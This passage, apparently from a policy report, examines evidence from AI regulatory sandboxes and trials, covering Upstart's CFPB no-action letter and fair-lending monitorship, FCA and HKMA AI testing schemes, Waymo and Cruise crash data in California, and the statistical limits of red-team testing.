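The FCA chose firms it thought promising, so simply comparing them with other firms would overstate the sandbox's effect. To address this, the researchers used comparable firms as controls. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so they also compared firms already in the sandbox with those that entered later, since the FCA eventually chose both. The team's earlier paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, reports similar results with this method. Comparing entrants this way accounts well for lasting differences between firms but less well for timing, because a firm may apply just as its product becomes ready to sell, which is also when investors become interested.

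The gains were largest for small and young firms. More of the money came from first-time investors and investors outside the UK, who would have known less about the firms. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from entry. The researchers concluded that the sandbox gave investors information and made the rules cheaper to deal with.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither depends on whether the product was good for customers. A lender that overcharges confused borrowers may be more profitable than an honest one, so it may last longer and raise more money, which would let it overcharge more people. Survival would be a better sign of safety if customers could quickly recognise a bad product and leave, but someone with an unsuitable pension may not find out for 20 years.

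Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) also began by asking whether the sandbox helps participating companies grow and raise funding. They noted that policymakers talk about benefits to the public, while entrepreneurs and investors see the sandbox as a route to investment. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare complaints, refunds, missed payments and refusals among customers of sandbox firms and customers of similar firms outside the sandbox.

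### Upstart's no-action letter

The best-documented AI case in finance is Upstart, a US company whose software decides on loans for banks and other lenders. Its AI model uses ordinary credit records and less common information, such as education and employment history, to predict how likely an applicant is to default or repay early. A pricing system turns the prediction into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if at least one eligible lender accepts loans at that rate.

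In September 2017, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent Upstart a no-action letter. The CFPB said its staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart agreed to share information about its loan applications and decisions, its measures to reduce risks to consumers, and its model's effect on access to credit.

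The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* (2019) reports the main results, which compare Upstart's model with a traditional one.

| Measure | Upstart's model compared with the traditional model |
|---|---|
| Approvals, all applicants | 27% more |
| Average annual percentage rate (APR) on approved loans | 16% lower |
| Approvals, credit scores of 620 to 660 | About twice as many |
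| Approvals, applicants under 25 | 32% more |
| Approvals, incomes under $50,000 | 13% more |

Upstart produced these figures itself by applying its own model and a hypothetical traditional model to its applicants. The traditional model used standard application and credit-file data without machine learning. The CFPB did not replicate the simulations, and its update does not give the number of applicants.

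The comparison was a reasonable start, since nobody can test two models by giving the same person the same loan under each. But its results depend on how good the hypothetical model was, and a competing bank's real model might have approved more people than the hypothetical one did. The applicants could also have been untypical, because a lender that advertises its use of education data will probably attract people with good degrees and short credit histories, whom its model is most likely to favour.

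Approval helps a borrower only if the loan is affordable. Defaulting may leave someone with a damaged credit record and more debt. Upstart had committed to studying whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate, but the published highlights contain no default rates.

### Unequal approval rates

According to the 2019 update, approvals rose by between 23% and 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. The update also reported no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under the company's compliance plan. The CFPB gave Upstart a second no-action letter in November 2020.

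In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended certain colleges that serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but it began grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of average admission-test scores. It also adjusted those incomes so that minority-serving colleges would rank equally with others on average. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test Upstart's model independently.

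The firm and its statisticians measured disparities with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The monitors treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter in practice, a stricter test than the 0.80 rule of thumb used in US employment law.

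Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) reported that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) found the same problem for Black applicants in data from the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The second no-action letter was in force during all three quarters.

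These findings are consistent with the 2019 figures, because the pilot compared two models while the monitors compared groups of people under one model. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. If a new model approves 27% more people in each group, the rates become 50.8% and 40.6%. Both groups are approved more often, but the ratio is still 0.80 and the gap has grown from 8 percentage points to about 10. Even if Black approvals rose by 29% and white approvals by 23%, the ratio would be only 0.84.

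The monitors stressed that a low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, and that they often saw such disparities in other credit models. Upstart, in a response reported by National Mortgage News, called the disparities an industry-wide challenge that arose from decades of racial inequity. The monitors did not adjust their figures for differences in creditworthiness. That was still a sensible first step, because a factor that predicts default may exclude more people than necessary.

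The monitors found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs to the model were close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. However, their method could not examine combinations of inputs that the model creates internally. An applicant's college and job, for example, might each reveal little about race but together predict it quite well.

### The dispute over a fairer model

The monitors then looked for a version of the model that would reduce the disparity without predicting much worse. They found one that would probably have been workable, but Upstart updated its model before they finished, so they recommended that the company use their search method on future versions.

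Upstart accepted most of the monitors' recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), but the two sides could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Suppose the current model has an accuracy score of 80, but its true score could be anywhere from 79 to 81, and a fairer model scores 79.6. The monitors would treat the fairer model as good enough because its score falls within that range. Upstart would test the difference between the two models directly, and might find that the loss of 0.4 was small but real.

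Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference exists, because it tests both models on the same applicants. The monitors asked whether the difference was large enough to matter, which is closer to the legal question of whether the fairer model could reasonably meet the company's needs. The weakness of their method is that a model with little data behind it would have a wide range, so a much worse alternative could look acceptable. The monitors found the alternative essentially indistinguishable from the current model at predicting defaults, although Upstart also needed to predict early repayment. They acknowledged that a court might side with the company.

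The dispute matters beyond Upstart because a fairer model will often score slightly lower on the measure that developers used to build the original. If a lender rejects every alternative that is any less accurate, it can run an elaborate search each year and never change its model.

### How the arrangement ended

In April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The 2020 letter required it to give notice before making such changes. The CFPB wanted time to study the effects, so Upstart asked it to terminate the letter, and it did. Upstart could then change the model without waiting for approval.

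The CFPB did not announce a finding that Upstart had broken the law. But it lost its agreed right to review the model just as the company was about to change it substantially. The independent monitors had a similar problem when Upstart updated the model before they had finished searching for a fairer version. Both reviews would have been more useful if Upstart had been required to keep the old version available for comparison, or to run the new one as a shadow test while reviewers examined it.

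This case was also larger than most sandbox trials. Upstart's partners made 1.3 million loans in 2021, worth $11.8 billion. That was more than enough to study defaults and differences between groups, so the 2019 measure's main fault was its choice of comparison.

Economic conditions soon changed. On Upstart's *UPST Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), chief executive Dave Girouard said the company was approving about 40% fewer applicants than it would have a year earlier, because of higher interest rates and greater risk in the economy. This doesn't disprove the 27% figure, since a traditional lender would probably have become more cautious too, but applicants could not rely on the access to credit they would have had in a better year.

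### AI Live Testing in the UK

The FCA's AI Live Testing is a newer attempt to learn from AI in real financial services. The regulator runs it with Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing.

The first group consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. According to the FCA, many of their projects involved ordinary consumers, such as helping people resolve debts, giving financial advice, handling complaints or guiding spending and saving decisions. The second group consisted of Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds (again through Scottish Widows), Palindrome and UBS. The FCA says their uses include supporting investors, explaining credit scores, checking identities, detecting money laundering and enabling payments by AI agents.

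The FCA wants the tests to help firms work out how to evaluate their systems, monitor them in use and decide who is responsible for the risks. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports more specific questions from the 67 organisations that responded to the proposal, only 15 of which were regulated firms. The summary presents the respondents' views, not the regulator's policy.

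Some respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or a system needed 95%, and whether AI should match human staff or beat them. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to answer these questions. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system that never reports fraud is 99.9% accurate but useless. A firm needs to count missed frauds and false alarms separately, then compare both counts with those from its current process.

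Respondents also worried that models would perform worse as customers or markets changed, and that suppliers would update their models without telling the firms that use them. A few pointed out that companies often evaluate a model alone but then connect it to others, so the tests need to cover the whole chain. Others wanted to know how to test for rare events with severe consequences. A trial with a small group of customers is poorly suited to this because, by the rule of three, seeing no such events in a small sample doesn't rule them out.

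The FCA plans to finish the second group's tests by the end of 2026 and publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there is no overall account yet of what the trials found. On 19 October, it published its promised report on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026). The report's examples come from AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, ordinary supervision and discussions with industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the report as guidance to help firms apply existing rules to AI.

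The risks in the report include "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the regulator detected failings at more than 200 companies. The two Live Testing groups contain only 14 different companies, so the regulator must have found most of those failings through other work. In November, the FCA (2026) also launched a platform with real examples of how financial firms use AI, meant to help firms spot trends and opportunities rather than record failures.

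The evaluation should report exposure, a comparator, staff corrections and how long the firms followed their customers. If an AI system suggested a repayment plan in September 2026, a test that ended in December could show whether the customer made the first few payments, but not whether they cleared the debt.

### Hong Kong's generative AI sandbox

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has published more detailed results from a sandbox for generative AI, which produces text, images or video. In the first group, ten banks tested 15 uses, including fraud detection, credit assessment and customer chatbots. Much of the work consisted of technical trials at a government-backed computing centre, so the sandbox provides less evidence about live use than the FCA's scheme should.

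HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) presents large benefits, but most of the headline figures have no denominator.

| Result | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Suspicious transaction reports took 30–80% less time to prepare | Not given |
| Users rated 86% of outputs favourably | Not given |
| Users rated over 70% of credit assessments as valuable references | Not given |
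| The final news-analysis model beat the previous version about 70% of the time | 500 articles |
| A chatbot's answers underwent bias checks | More than 500 answers, but no scores given |

The missing numbers determine how precise the 86% figure is. If users had rated 50 outputs and liked 43, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. With 5,000 outputs, the range would be about 85% to 87%. Even then, users' approval would not show that the outputs were accurate.

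The test with 500 news articles has a clear sample size but a weaker judge. A bank trained a small language model to find investment opportunities in financial news, and used a large language model to decide which version gave better analysis. With 500 articles, the margin of error on the 70% preference is about four percentage points. However, the bank had trained the small model on reasoning written by a large language model, so the test may be circular in the same way as Philips's test in the AI Airlock. A better test would measure how well the investments later performed.

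Another bank fine-tuned a model on 1,000 example narratives to write reports on suspected money laundering. The model's scores on two measures of similarity to human-written reports rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86, where 1 is the maximum. This shows that the model learned how such reports are written, but, as with AutoMedica's similarity scores, a high score doesn't rule out a serious factual error. The HKMA doesn't say how many reports were in the test.

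The bias checks were better designed. A bank asked its chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for one characteristic, such as the customer's age or nationality. It then hid those characteristics in the answers and compared the answers' wording, meaning, clarity and tone. This can reveal unequal treatment that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Publishing how many pairs differed, and how, would have shown other banks whether the problem was common.

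The evidence suggests that the banks found promising ways to save time and some useful methods for testing. The HKMA made a stronger claim than the evidence supports when it concluded that the sandbox had "conclusively demonstrated the transformative potential" of generative AI in banking. In August 2026, the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* announced a larger scheme with Hong Kong's securities, insurance and pension regulators. Its 36 projects involve 30 financial institutions, which gives the regulators a chance to require sample sizes and comparators from the start.

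### Why short trials miss financial harm

Many financial harms take longer to appear than a sandbox trial lasts. Suppose a lender uses AI to approve 100 three-year loans a month for six months, and 9% of the borrowers eventually default, with defaults spread evenly over each loan's term. When the trial ends, the average loan is only three months old, and the lender would expect to have seen four or five of an eventual 54 defaults. If the AI were much worse and 13.5% of borrowers eventually defaulted, the lender would expect to have seen about seven. These numbers are too small to reliably tell the two systems apart.

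Actual defaults are hard to observe early, because lenders often don't record one until a borrower is several payments behind. A regulator can use missed first payments as an early warning, but some borrowers who start well will later lose a job or face higher bills, so it makes sense to require participants to report on the same loans for a year or two after the trial. Mistaken refusals are harder to detect than defaults, because a person who never received a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it.

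Discrimination is also difficult to see, because each refusal may have a believable explanation, such as a short credit history, and the applicant doesn't know how the lender treated everyone else. The pattern appears only when someone compares large groups. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 43% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.86, which would have concerned Upstart's monitors. But a trial would need about 800 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The monitors also had to estimate applicants' race, and they left out some smaller groups because the estimates were too unreliable.

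Someone also has to test for discriminatory patterns. In a settlement that National Law Review describes, Massachusetts alleged that a student-loan company had never tested its AI models for discriminatory effects. The state also alleged that the company's use of default rates at applicants' colleges led to worse results for some racial groups. The *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* states that the federal agency's fair-lending work has since "shifted significantly" to match the current administration's priorities. Independent reviews like Upstart's could become more important if regulators do less of this work.

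A trial at one company also cannot show what happens when many companies use the same model. In its application for the second no-action letter, Upstart (2020) presented its shared model as an advantage because every loan on the platform helps train it, so each partner benefits from the others' data. But an error in the model can also reach all the partners at once.

If 20 lenders each use a model with a 5% chance of badly misjudging borrowers in the next recession, one lender on average will get it wrong, whether the models fail independently or all the lenders use the same one. The chance that six or more models fail together is about 1 in 3,000 if they fail independently, but a shared model has a 5% chance of failing at all 20 lenders at once. A shared model is also worse for borrowers, because someone whom one lender wrongly refuses will get the same answer from the other 19.

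Lenders that build their own models can have the same problem if they copy a successful competitor or train on similar data. Twenty sandbox trials might all go well without revealing it, since each firm would test its model under the same good economic conditions. A regulator is better placed to find the weakness because it can give every participant the same difficult cases, such as borrowers' records from an earlier recession, and check whether their models make the same mistakes.

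## Automated vehicles tested on public roads under permit

Crashes are easier to count than unfair loan refusals, and since 2014 California has required companies testing automated vehicles to report crashes. California's permit system works like a sandbox, though the state does not call it one. A company may do something the state would otherwise forbid, within limits the regulator sets, and must report what happens before it can do more. Unlike most sandboxes, the permit system leads directly to commercial service, so crash data can keep accumulating long after the trial.

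Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Its cars have "Level 4" automation, which means they need no human driver under certain conditions, such as in a particular area or type of weather.

### California's stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase (500,000 for heavy vehicles) and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate California Public Utilities Commission requirements, which the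 new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The first phase resembles the start of Utah's prescription pilot, because in both a human can stop a mistake before it harms anyone. The second phase removes that protection, although remote staff may still send the car guidance.

The 50,000-mile requirement can expose a system that crashes often, but it can't show that a system is as safe as a human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that human drivers in four US urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, a driver would have about an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case.

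The new rules also expand what companies must report. Besides collisions, companies must provide data on miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and immobilisations, in which a vehicle gets stuck. Police can send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. These partial limits are useful because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole service over a moderate fault. The DMV can also restrict or suspend a company's permits if its vehicles enter an area that emergency officials have closed to them. Some of these provisions took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

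### Disengagement reports

For years, California's best-known statistic on automated driving came from disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off because of a fault, or when the safety driver takes over for safety reasons. Companies reported them every year, and journalists often ranked the companies by miles driven between disengagements.

Rankings based on takeover rates were a poor guide to safety because they depended on where a company tested and how readily its drivers intervened. Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles in a busy city centre and its drivers take over 50 times, once preventing a crash. Another drives the same distance on quiet roads with five takeovers, two of which prevent crashes. The first company looks ten times worse, although its software came close to crashing half as often. The rankings also give companies a reason to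 discourage drivers from taking over as a precaution. Once a company removes the safety driver, there are no takeovers from the driving seat to count.

Early crash reports were also easy to misread. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers September 2014 to March 2017, calculated that automated vehicles drove about 42,000 miles per accident, compared with about 500,000 for conventional vehicles. But companies had to report accidents that caused any damage, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. In the most common type of accident, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind. *Autonomous Vehicles*, another early study of the California reports, found the automated vehicle at fault in only one of 12 accidents.

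The measures in the 2026 rules should be more useful, since cars can brake hard or get stuck with or without someone in the driving seat. They still need careful interpretation, because a car is right to brake hard for a child, and a company could lower its hard-braking count by making its cars slower to react.

### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of US drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) reports that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. The figure follows from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the human death rate per mile (0.0000000109).

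*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test driving alone could not prove automated vehicles safe before they went on sale, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distances. That conclusion was right about testing before release, but commercial service has since accumulated miles much faster than test fleets could.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page. That was up from about 171 million six months earlier. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in July and reached roughly 350 million by early December.

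Passing 275 million miles does not settle the question, however. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million. The rate for human drivers in the calculation covers the whole country, including rural roads and freeways, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo also updated its software many times over those miles, so they were not all driven by the same system.

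### Waymo compared with human drivers

The best independent comparison is the July 2026 preprint by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. They used crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, they counted 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024.

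Many of the crashes were minor bumps that a human driver would not have reported. The three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to the cars' expensive sensors. They kept 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymos without a driver, and compared the Waymo crash rate with police records from the same areas.

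The first two rows of the table show their results, and the other three show Waymo's own. Waymo gives its confidence intervals only in charts, so the ranges for its results are calculated from its crash counts, with the human crash rate treated as exact.

| Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
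| 50 million, 2021–24 | Crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| 50 million, 2021–24 | Crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

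Waymo and Teoh and colleagues report similar reductions in injury crashes but use different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo adds an allowance for crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police records for a wider urban area. They also applied a stricter test to Waymo's crashes, so their rates are lower for both Waymo and human drivers. It is reassuring that two different methods gave similar results, but neither human rate is precise enough to rely on by itself.

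*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and other Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than for human drivers, with a 95% range of 87% to 99%. Being hit from behind is harder for an automated car to avoid. In the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human drivers, but the range includes no difference. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

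### Objections to the comparisons

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, against 76% in Phoenix, and suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the gap. That judgement affects the result. Police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers considered too minor to report, 42% of the borderline ones and 68% of the clearly reportable ones. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed those averages, police were involved in about 83 of them, rather than the 64 counted. Using 83 would still make Waymo's rate 59% lower than the human one.

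Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which also complicates the comparison because fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every company that files federal reports. Among the more serious crashes of cars without a driver on board, it found that someone was injured in 28% overall, but in 44% of those in which the car had passengers. If all the Waymo crashes had carried the higher risk, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 70% instead of 81%. This correction is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes or take place at different times.

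The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. It is the right benchmark for asking whether replacing today's traffic with Waymos would reduce crashes, but someone deciding whether to replace a sober professional driver in a new car needs a stricter one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis that partly meets this need. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analysed insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles and found that injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people in the latest cars.

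*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurance association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently. This request is reasonable because a car that crashes a third as often could still cost more to insure if each repair involves several damaged sensors.

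### What the data can settle

The data are good enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes, and fewer injury crashes, than human drivers on surface streets in the cities studied. Early results were less clear for rarer types of crash. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. With five times as many miles, Waymo counted nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 it would expect from human drivers.

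Deaths remain harder to assess. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1.1 over 50 million miles. They were in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. One fatal crash or none over that distance would be strong evidence of an improvement, but Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how many crashes were fatal.

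The comparisons also do not apply to freeways, which both human rates exclude, or to snow, which is rare in the cities studied. In 2026, according to its blog, Waymo opened its service to the public in Houston and Dallas and began preparing for driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Its published comparison covers none of these cities. Low crash rates elsewhere are a reason for optimism about these cities, but Allcott's energy study is a reason not to assume that later sites will match the first ones.

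### The Cruise crash and what regulators saw

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck the pedestrian, then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and the employees had not pointed out the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation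 of safety information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging.

The most important failure was specific to the automated system, which moved off without recognising that someone was underneath. Even an accurate crash count would have hidden this, because another driver caused the first impact and a table might have listed the event as one serious injury in a crash that Cruise did not start. A regulator could learn of the failure only from the complete video or the car's data, both of which Cruise controlled. Regulators would be less likely to miss such failures if companies automatically had to hand over the original recordings of every serious crash.

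Written descriptions are a weak substitute for recordings. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted parts of nearly all the federal crash narratives and had redacted some entirely. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives and compared the results with the boxes companies had ticked on the same forms. In 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment, the narrative never mentioned the airbag and the model classified the crash as one for which police would not need a report. The point of contact suggested that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the narrative. A company's wording can therefore affect research based on its reports, though these results aren't evidence of concealment, since the companies disclosed the facts elsewhere on the form.

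Cruise's crash rate is also hard to establish because the company did not publish mileage the way Waymo does. The IIHS study found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023, but could not calculate a rate. An earlier study by Chen and Shladover, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used mileage reported to the state and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's in San Francisco, but it covered only about 750,000 Cruise miles and one million Waymo miles.

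### School buses and other late failures

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymos slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

A software update caused the problem, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The update, dated 20 August, changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software sometimes misjudged a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the company had installed the update widely.

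Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July, before this version of the software existed. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, the cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought earlier incidents were likely. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, so the problem would not have appeared in any crash rate.

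The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The problem continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The car had no driver but still relied on a person's judgment, so a test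 of the software alone would have missed this failure.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are not a perfect standard. A fair comparison of Waymos and human drivers would count violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Miles are the wrong measure of exposure because a car can drive thousands of miles at night or during school holidays without meeting a school bus.

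In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. By then Waymo had spent a year trying to correct the fault, which no one had identified in its first 100 million miles.

Expansion to new kinds of road also revealed failures. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in 2021–24, so those miles provided no evidence of how they would handle freeway roadworks. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA warned that the software could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In another 2026 recall, NHTSA reported that cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated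 its maps. Both responses sensibly returned the cars to conditions more like those in which they had done well.

### Other companies and countries

No other US company has published enough driverless mileage for a comparable study. Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to iFeng's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Human drivers would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, so even having no crashes would be weak evidence that Tesla's cars were safer.

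Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, so the analysis could include companies that do not publish mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio of automated cars hitting the vehicle in front to being hit from behind was about 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers. Without the company that filed the most reports, the ratio was 0.14, with a wide range from zero to 0.45. This suggests that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. The ratio does not measure how often they crash overall, because a car that had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same ratio.

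No British crash rate is available to compare with the American ones. The British government planned to allow small commercial pilots without safety drivers from spring 2026, before its Automated Vehicles Act takes full effect. In autumn 2026, Waymo's blog still described its London service as a plan. Results from Phoenix may not apply to London, which has narrower streets, more rain and traffic on the left.

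### Why roads provide the strongest evidence

Federal crash totals can wrongly suggest a sharp decline in safety when they are not adjusted for miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 537 incidents involving automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo, which accounts for about two-thirds of the reports, drove roughly 40 million driverless miles in 2024 and 120 million in 2025, so its mileage tripled while the total number of incidents almost doubled. The two totals are also not fully comparable because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025.

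Researchers can make this kind of correction because a mile is a clear unit, and they can compare the result with police records of human crashes on similar streets. Companies must also report crashes, even when the details reflect badly on them. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The health and finance pilots lacked this combination of exposure data, compulsory reporting and a human baseline.

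Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so in most of the country Waymo could stop publishing its mileage figures. California's new rules make mileage reporting compulsory. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

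## Adversarial testing inside a sandbox

Crash rates and trial results mostly describe ordinary use. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. They may act as dishonest customers or criminals, and they keep changing their approach until something works or they run out of time. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists adversarial testing separately from "simulation testing", which is non-adversarial.

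### What an attack can prove

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible and gives some idea of what it takes to cause it. It doesn't show how often harm occurs in normal use, because testers choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble. If 40 out of 100 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 40% of customers will get a bad answer.

A trial with ordinary users has the opposite weakness. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice only in response to an unusual kind of message that one in 100,000 ordinary users would send. A trial with 1,250 users would have about a 99% chance of recording no incidents. A skilled tester might find the fault in an afternoon. Both results would be correct, and a regulator would need both to understand the system.

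Failed attacks are harder to interpret. By the rule of three, a tester who makes 300 similar attempts without success has ruled out only success rates above about 1% per attempt. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even this estimate assumes that the attacker uses the same methods as the tester, and a more inventive attacker may use others.

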